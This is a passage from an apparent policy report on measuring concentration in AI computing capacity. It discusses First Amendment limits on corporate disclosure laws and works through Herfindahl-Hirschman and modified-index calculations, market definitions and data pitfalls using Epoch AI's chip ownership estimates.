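This objection deserves a lot of weight, because computing capacity also has only a few large sellers. In the US bond market, publishing prices made trading cheaper, but bonds have many more buyers and sellers. US antitrust agencies used to regard a price survey in healthcare as safe if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. A survey of the five hyperscalers weighted by computing power would have failed even the old test, since Google owns about 35% of their combined total on Epoch AI's estimates. But the danger comes from recent prices, so the Danish case is not an argument against publishing shareholders or numbers of chips.

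### What US courts allow

In the United States, a law that makes companies publish information must also comply with the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech includes a right not to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use. Strict scrutiny, the default, requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and few laws pass. If the information counts as commercial speech, the law need only directly advance a substantial government interest without demanding more than necessary. The easiest test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. Most disclosure laws pass it, but judges disagree about when to use it.

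The conflict minerals case shows that a few required words can get part of a disclosure rule struck down. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make listed companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Some companies that could not rule this out had to describe their products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that this description violated the First Amendment, because it effectively made companies accept some of the blame for a war. The court largely upheld the rest of the rule and reaffirmed its decision in August 2015, according to Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015).

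Companies therefore still had to investigate and report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reviewed a sample of the first reports and found that 67% of the companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. A chip maker that had to identify the final users of its chips might have similar difficulty.

California requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law forced it to speak and to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, but applied the middle level of legal scrutiny rather than the most lenient, and warned that xAI might still win. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical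 of xAI at a hearing on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

A ruling on greenhouse gas reporting is more useful for predicting what would happen to a law on AI ownership. On 9 November 2026 the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to block a California rule that makes large companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, because that information concerns other people's conduct and companies would often have to estimate it. It also objected to a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risks, which involve predictions and opinions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures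 in Place* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and one of the three judges would have blocked the reports on companies' own emissions too.

By the same reasoning, a state could probably make a neocloud publish how many chips it owns and how much capacity it has promised to each customer. It would be riskier to make Nvidia publish who ultimately uses its chips, or to make a company predict who would bear the loss if a data centre failed. Lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by having every company in the chain report only its direct customers and having officials link the reports.

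Oregon's drug-price case also suggests that disclosure laws should ask for numbers instead of explanations. Two of the three judges upheld the whole reporting requirement. The third objected to making companies explain price increases but accepted that they had to report prices and sales revenue. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and xAI filed a brief there in March 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026). If they take the case and rule against Oregon, states could find it harder to defend any law that makes companies report business information.

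## Whether reported data can measure concentration

Even if companies reported their chips, stakes and contracts, and researchers could see the reports, the researchers would still have to turn them into a measure of concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of companies' market shares, which gives large companies more weight. A company with 20% of a market adds 400 points, while twenty companies with 1% each add only 20 in total. Four equal companies give an HHI of 2,500, but Estache, Katte and Kieffer (2022) point out that a company with about 49% and many small rivals can give the same number. The index therefore can't show by itself whether one company dominates.

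US antitrust agencies call a market "highly concentrated" when its HHI is above 1,800. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The previous guidelines set these thresholds at 200 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect (JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*), and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), which covers the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, and merging companies can rebut the presumption. The agencies said that experience and evidence supported the lower thresholds but did not specify the evidence, so a market at 1,790 should not look much safer than one at 1,810.

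### What the published totals allow

Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025, which it worked out from chip makers' sales and analysts' figures, give Google about 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four hyperscalers 46% together. That leaves 29% for everyone else. If nobody owns more than Google, these totals allow a wide range:

| | Google | Four other hyperscalers | Everyone else | HHI |
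|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% (625 points) | 11.5% each (529) | Countless tiny owners (about 0) | 1,154 |
| Highest | 25% (625 points) | 25%, 21% and almost nothing for the other two (1,066) | One owner with 25%, one with 4% (641) | 2,332 |

The lowest case is about as concentrated as a market with nine equal owners, and the highest is about as concentrated as a market with four. The 1,800 threshold falls between them, so the totals are not enough to determine whether ownership is highly concentrated.

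Estimates for individual companies narrow the range a lot. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents: about 5 million for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Out of 20 million worldwide, those are shares of roughly 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11.25% and 5%. The squares of these percentages add up to 1,239, which is the new minimum of the range.

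The maximum HHI depends on how large the unnamed owners are. If one of them could be as large as Google, the HHI could still reach 1,878. But a single unnamed owner would need about 23% of the world's AI compute, or 4.6 million H100-equivalents, to push it past 1,800. That is more than Microsoft has, and nobody could keep so many data centres secret. It is much more likely that no unnamed owner is larger than Oracle, which has 5%. CoreWeave has about 4%, and all Chinese companies together have just over 5%. With Oracle's share as the limit, the maximum falls to 1,378, well below 1,800.

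This range treats the five company estimates as exact, but they are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Google's own TPU chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If everyone else's chips stay the same, the minimum HHI could be anywhere from about 1,130 to 1,300. That 170-point spread is slightly wider than the 139 points of uncertainty about all the unnamed owners, so a single figure from Google for its TPU total would reduce the uncertainty about concentration more than a complete register of neoclouds would.

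### Owners or users

The shares look very different if researchers assign compute to whoever uses it. The first column below divides each company's chips by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The second divides the compute that its AI developers use by the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running.

| Company | Share by ownership | Share by AI developer's use |
|---|---|---|
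| Google (DeepMind) | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 17.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | 12.5% | Unknown |
| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 11% | 6% |
| Oracle | 5% | No comparable developer |
| SpaceXAI | 3% | 4% |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 11% |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 7% |

The five developers with known figures contribute only about 325 points to an HHI based on compute use. If no other user were larger than OpenAI, the index would be at most about 970. Compute would then look much less concentrated than it does when measured by ownership, because the big cloud companies rent to many customers.

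That result depends on what counts as one user. Google's search and advertising systems also run on AI chips and, on Epoch AI's assumptions, use about 0.7 million H100-equivalents beyond what DeepMind uses. An antitrust authority would normally count a parent company and its divisions as one firm. Google's total would then be 2.3 million, more than OpenAI's, and the minimum would rise by about another 110 points.

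Counting compute by owner helps identify who could refuse to rent it out or raise its price, while counting by user is better for finding out who can train the largest models. Long contracts make this distinction less clear. Amazon owns the chips it rents to Anthropic, but it can't give them to somebody else while the contract lasts.

### What counts as the market

Calculating an HHI also requires a defined market, and ownership data do not define one. In merger cases, US agencies often ask whether a single seller of every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, the market is too narrow and the agencies add those products to it.

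Measuring concentration in AI chips requires deciding which chips belong in the same market, and that depends on facts that no ownership form records. A developer that has written its software for Nvidia's chips may need months to move to Google's, or may already use both. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* distinguishes three main uses of the hyperscalers' chips: renting them to customers, running in-house AI labs, and powering products such as advertising and search. Epoch AI doesn't know which use is the largest. Meta has no cloud business, so a start-up can't rent its chips, and arguably they belong in a different market from the chips that cloud providers rent out.

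Four possible definitions give these results for the end of 2025:

| What counts as the market | HHI |
|---|---|
| All AI chips, by owner | 1,239 to 1,378 |
| AI chips for rent, by owner | About 1,410 |
| All running AI compute, by user | 325 to 970 |
| Compute of the five leading developers only, by user | 2,219 |

The figure for rented chips is very rough. It includes half of Google's chips and all of Microsoft's, Amazon's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's, and is based on the assumption that many small neoclouds hold most of the remaining chips outside China. Microsoft and Amazon certainly keep some of their chips for their own use. If Microsoft kept half, the HHI would drop to about 1,210.

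Only the last figure is above 1,800, and it too is fragile because it leaves out other developers that train advanced models, including several in China. If many small developers together used 0.7 million H100-equivalents, including them would bring the HHI below 1,800. A researcher who wants a high or low HHI can find a defensible market definition that produces it.

Better data would not end arguments over how to define a market. In November 2025 the FTC lost its case to break up Meta, even though it had years of internal documents and usage data. The agency had defined the market as social networks for friends and family, but the judge decided that Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube and therefore had no monopoly.

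The unit used to measure computing capacity can also change the result. H100-equivalents measure peak speed, but a chip that serves AI agents also needs plenty of fast memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak speed but about 73% of its capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same study.

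A company that owned only Blackwells and had 10% of capacity measured by peak speed would therefore have nearly 15% of capacity for agents. A company with the same 10% in other chips would have about 5% on average. Epoch AI considers conversion by peak speed most accurate for training. The estimate for agents comes from a model of one demanding workload, and in a test with the Chinese AI model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips delivered only about half the predicted performance.

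### Adding minority stakes

The ordinary HHI treats companies as independent even if one owns part of another. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a framework for such stakes, from which economists get the modified HHI, or MHHI. AlixPartners' *A Simple Index of Common Ownership* (2019) gives its general form:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

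Here *s* is a company's market share, βᵢₖ is investor *i*'s share of company *k*'s equity, and γᵢⱼ is the same investor's share of control over company *j*. The fraction measures how much the people who control company *j* gain from a dollar of profit at company *k*, compared with a dollar at *j* itself. When *j* and *k* are the same company, the fraction is 1. Those terms add up to the ordinary HHI, and the remaining terms are what the stakes add to it.

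Take an invented market in which a cloud company has a 20% share and a rival has 30%. The cloud company buys 9% of the rival as a silent stake, which brings a share of the profits but no influence. When it now wins a customer from the rival, it loses 9 cents for every dollar of profit the rival loses, so it has slightly less reason to compete. The stake adds

0.09 × 20 × 30 = 54 points

The rival's behaviour adds no points, because the people who run it own no part of the cloud company. Doubling the stake to 18% would double the addition to 108 points. A full merger of the two companies would add 2 × 20 × 30, or 1,200 points.

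Now suppose that the same 9% brought complete control of the rival. The cloud company would still weigh the rival's profits at 9 cents on the dollar when making its own decisions. But it would also make the rival's decisions, and there it would care far more about itself. It would keep a whole dollar of its own profit and only 9 cents of the rival's, so its own profit would count 1/0.09, or about 11 times, as much. The formula gives

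(0.09 + 1/0.09) × 20 × 30 ≈ 6,720 points

This is more than five times the effect of a merger. If a third company had the other half of the market, the total would be about 10,520, higher than the 10,000 of a pure monopoly.

The arithmetic is correct, and the reasoning behind it is sensible. An owner of 100% of both companies would not ruin one to help the other, but a controller with a 9% stake in a rival might close the rival's best product to send customers to its own. In practice, the other shareholders would probably sue, and directors have legal duties to them, so the 6,720 points are better read as a warning about the incentive than as a measurement.

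Control need not even be complete to produce this result. The table keeps the invented market shares and changes only the terms of the stake:

| Cloud company's position in its rival | Points added |
|---|---|
| 9%, no influence | 54 |
| 18%, no influence | 108 |
| 9% of the votes; one other shareholder has 91% | 119 |
| 9% of the votes; ten others have 9.1% each | 648 |
| 9% of the votes; countless tiny shareholders have the rest | 6,720 |
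| 9%, complete control | 6,720 |

In the middle rows, the formula gives each investor control in proportion to its votes. If all the other shareholders are tiny, each has almost no weight, and the cloud company's 9% counts as full control. That may be roughly right if the small shareholders never vote together, but badly wrong if they do. An analyst would therefore also need data on the other 91%, and most registers leave out small holdings.

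Data on the size of a stake is therefore less important than data on the rights attached to it. Doubling the hypothetical stake adds 54 points, while changing its rights can add more than 6,600. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the formula treats them as silent. But FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had a right to be consulted by its AI partner. The formula has no obvious place for such a right, so an analyst would have to choose a value for γ.

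The calculation can also use real figures. If the compute of the five leading developers made up the whole market, Google DeepMind would have 25.8% of it and Anthropic 19.4%. Google's 13.4% of Anthropic, treated as a silent stake, would add about 67 points to the 2,219. Even this rough calculation is impossible for Microsoft's much larger stake in OpenAI, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how much compute its own developers use.

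Economists disagree about control even in industries with far better data. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, called knowledge of how ownership turns into control "unsettled". A slide in the New York State Bar Association's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019) reads, "We do not know very well how to measure control."

### When mandatory data mislead

Researchers can get concentration badly wrong even when companies file accurate reports. For example, finance researchers often calculated an industry's HHI from Compustat, a commercial database of listed companies' accounts. *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (2009), by Ashiq Ali, Sandy Klasa and Eric Yeung, compared these figures with the US Census Bureau's, which also cover private companies. The correlation was only about 13%, which means the listed-company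 figures explained less than 2% of the variation in the census figures.

Several published findings about concentrated industries disappeared when the census measure replaced the listed-company one. One reason was that the listed-company measure also reflected whether an industry was in decline. The error came from the absence of private companies, not from the accounts themselves.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI compute, because all five hyperscalers are publicly listed. A researcher who treated their chips as the whole market would get an HHI of about 2,440, roughly double the minimum for all owners and far above the 1,800 threshold.

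The errors in shareholding data are more ordinary. Institutions that manage at least $100 million of US-listed shares must report their holdings every quarter on the SEC's Form 13F. Economists use these reports to study common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found so many problems in the standard commercial version of the data that they rebuilt it from the original filings for *Common Ownership in America* (2021). The original filings have weaknesses too. In 2010 the SEC's inspector general found that no SEC office was responsible for reviewing them. Institutions can also appear to own a combined total of more than 100% of a company, because when a short seller borrows shares and sells them, both the lender and the buyer may report them.

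Even accurate data on shareholdings can be the wrong measure of concentration. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used the modified HHI to study airlines and estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found that the link with fares came from the market shares in the index rather than from ownership or control. The result also depended on who the researchers thought controlled an airline during bankruptcy, when shareholders still own their shares but the court and creditors have most of the power.

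The airline dispute is a reason to publish ownership stakes and market shares in AI separately. If a single index combines them, readers can't tell which one caused a change in the index.

### Thresholds and borders

Any reporting rule leaves out small owners, but this has a limited effect on the HHI. If the missing owners together have *U*% of the market and none has more than *c*%, they can add at most *U* × *c* points. For example, if every company with at least 1% of the world's AI compute had to report, and the companies below that threshold had 29% between them, the missing companies could add at most 29 points.

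Reported data can measure concentration only if the government knows total AI computing capacity and the reporting threshold applies to a whole corporate group. BIS proposed a threshold for each cluster instead. Without the capacity total, researchers would again have to treat the reporting companies as the entire market. The government could estimate the total from chip makers' sales, as Epoch AI does now.

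Foreign companies are harder to include. American and European regulators cannot make a company in China list the chips in its own buildings, and smugglers will not report theirs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

Even this gap has a fairly small effect on a worldwide HHI, though it matters much more for export control. By Epoch AI's highest estimate, smugglers had brought 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about 8% of the world total. If a single buyer had all of them, which is very unlikely, that would add 64 points to the index.

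Borders affect measured concentration more if they divide the market. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, so their compute may not compete directly with everyone else's. Excluding their 5% share of compute raises the minimum HHI from 1,239 for the whole world to about 1,370 for the rest of the world. Epoch AI's data put all Chinese owners in one group, so nobody can use them to calculate an HHI for China.

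### Delay and reorganisation

Annual reports would quickly go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of the year was added during it. A company that started the year with 25% of the stock and bought nothing would have ended with about 8%.

Rental contracts can change concentration even faster. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If everything else had stayed as it was at the end of 2025, moving those chips from one developer to the other would have raised the HHI of the five leading developers by about 140 points without changing the HHI by ownership. If companies filed a form only each January, such a deal could go unreported for most of a year.

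Companies may also reorganise to stay out of the data, just as some structure mergers to avoid filing. Suppose Microsoft sold its chips to ten separate investment vehicles and leased them back. If chips are counted by legal owner, Microsoft's 17.5% share contributes 306 points to the HHI, but ten owners with 1.75% each would contribute only 31. The index would fall by about 275 points even though Microsoft still ran the same machines. Most such deals would have other purposes, such as borrowing more cheaply, but they would affect the data in the same way.

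A rule could count leased chips as the lessee's, but the parties could then shorten the lease or sell computing as a service. The more an official number matters, the more effort companies will put into how they arrange these contracts. Asking companies about title, use and control separately would help, because hiding all three is harder than hiding title alone.

### What bounds and trends can do

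These problems rule out an exact index, but a range is often enough. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should show what the data alone imply before adding assumptions, because stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. For AI compute by owner, the totals alone put the index between 1,154 and 2,332. Adding the company estimates narrows the range to 1,239 to 1,878, and also assuming that no other owner is larger than Oracle narrows it to 1,239 to 1,378. Readers who doubt the last assumption can use the second range.

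Even imprecise ranges can settle some merger questions. If the market were all AI chips, Amazon's purchase of CoreWeave would combine shares of 12.5% and about 4.2%, adding roughly 105 points to the HHI. The HHI would stay below 1,500 if no unnamed owner is larger than Oracle, so the merger would not trigger the agencies' presumption for markets above 1,800. If Google bought Microsoft, the HHI would rise by 875 points to more than 2,100. More precise shares would not change either result, but officials would still have to defend their choice of market.

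Trends can survive errors too, if the errors stay the same over time. If Epoch AI overestimates the hyperscalers' chips by a similar proportion every year, the rise in their share from 63% to 71% in two years is still informative. Concentration may also follow different trends by ownership and by use. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which two developers start with a combined 20%, and their share grows by a third each year because their compute grows faster than the world's. Their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years. If the two are equal in size, their contribution to the HHI rises from 200 to 800 points, even if the ownership figures stay flat.

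Errors that change over time can create a false trend. Epoch AI's correction for Oracle's double-counted chips raises the minimum HHI calculated from the company figures above from about 1,124 to 1,239, an increase large enough to matter in a merger case. Researchers should therefore compare each new figure with earlier years' figures recalculated by the same method, rather than the originally published ones.
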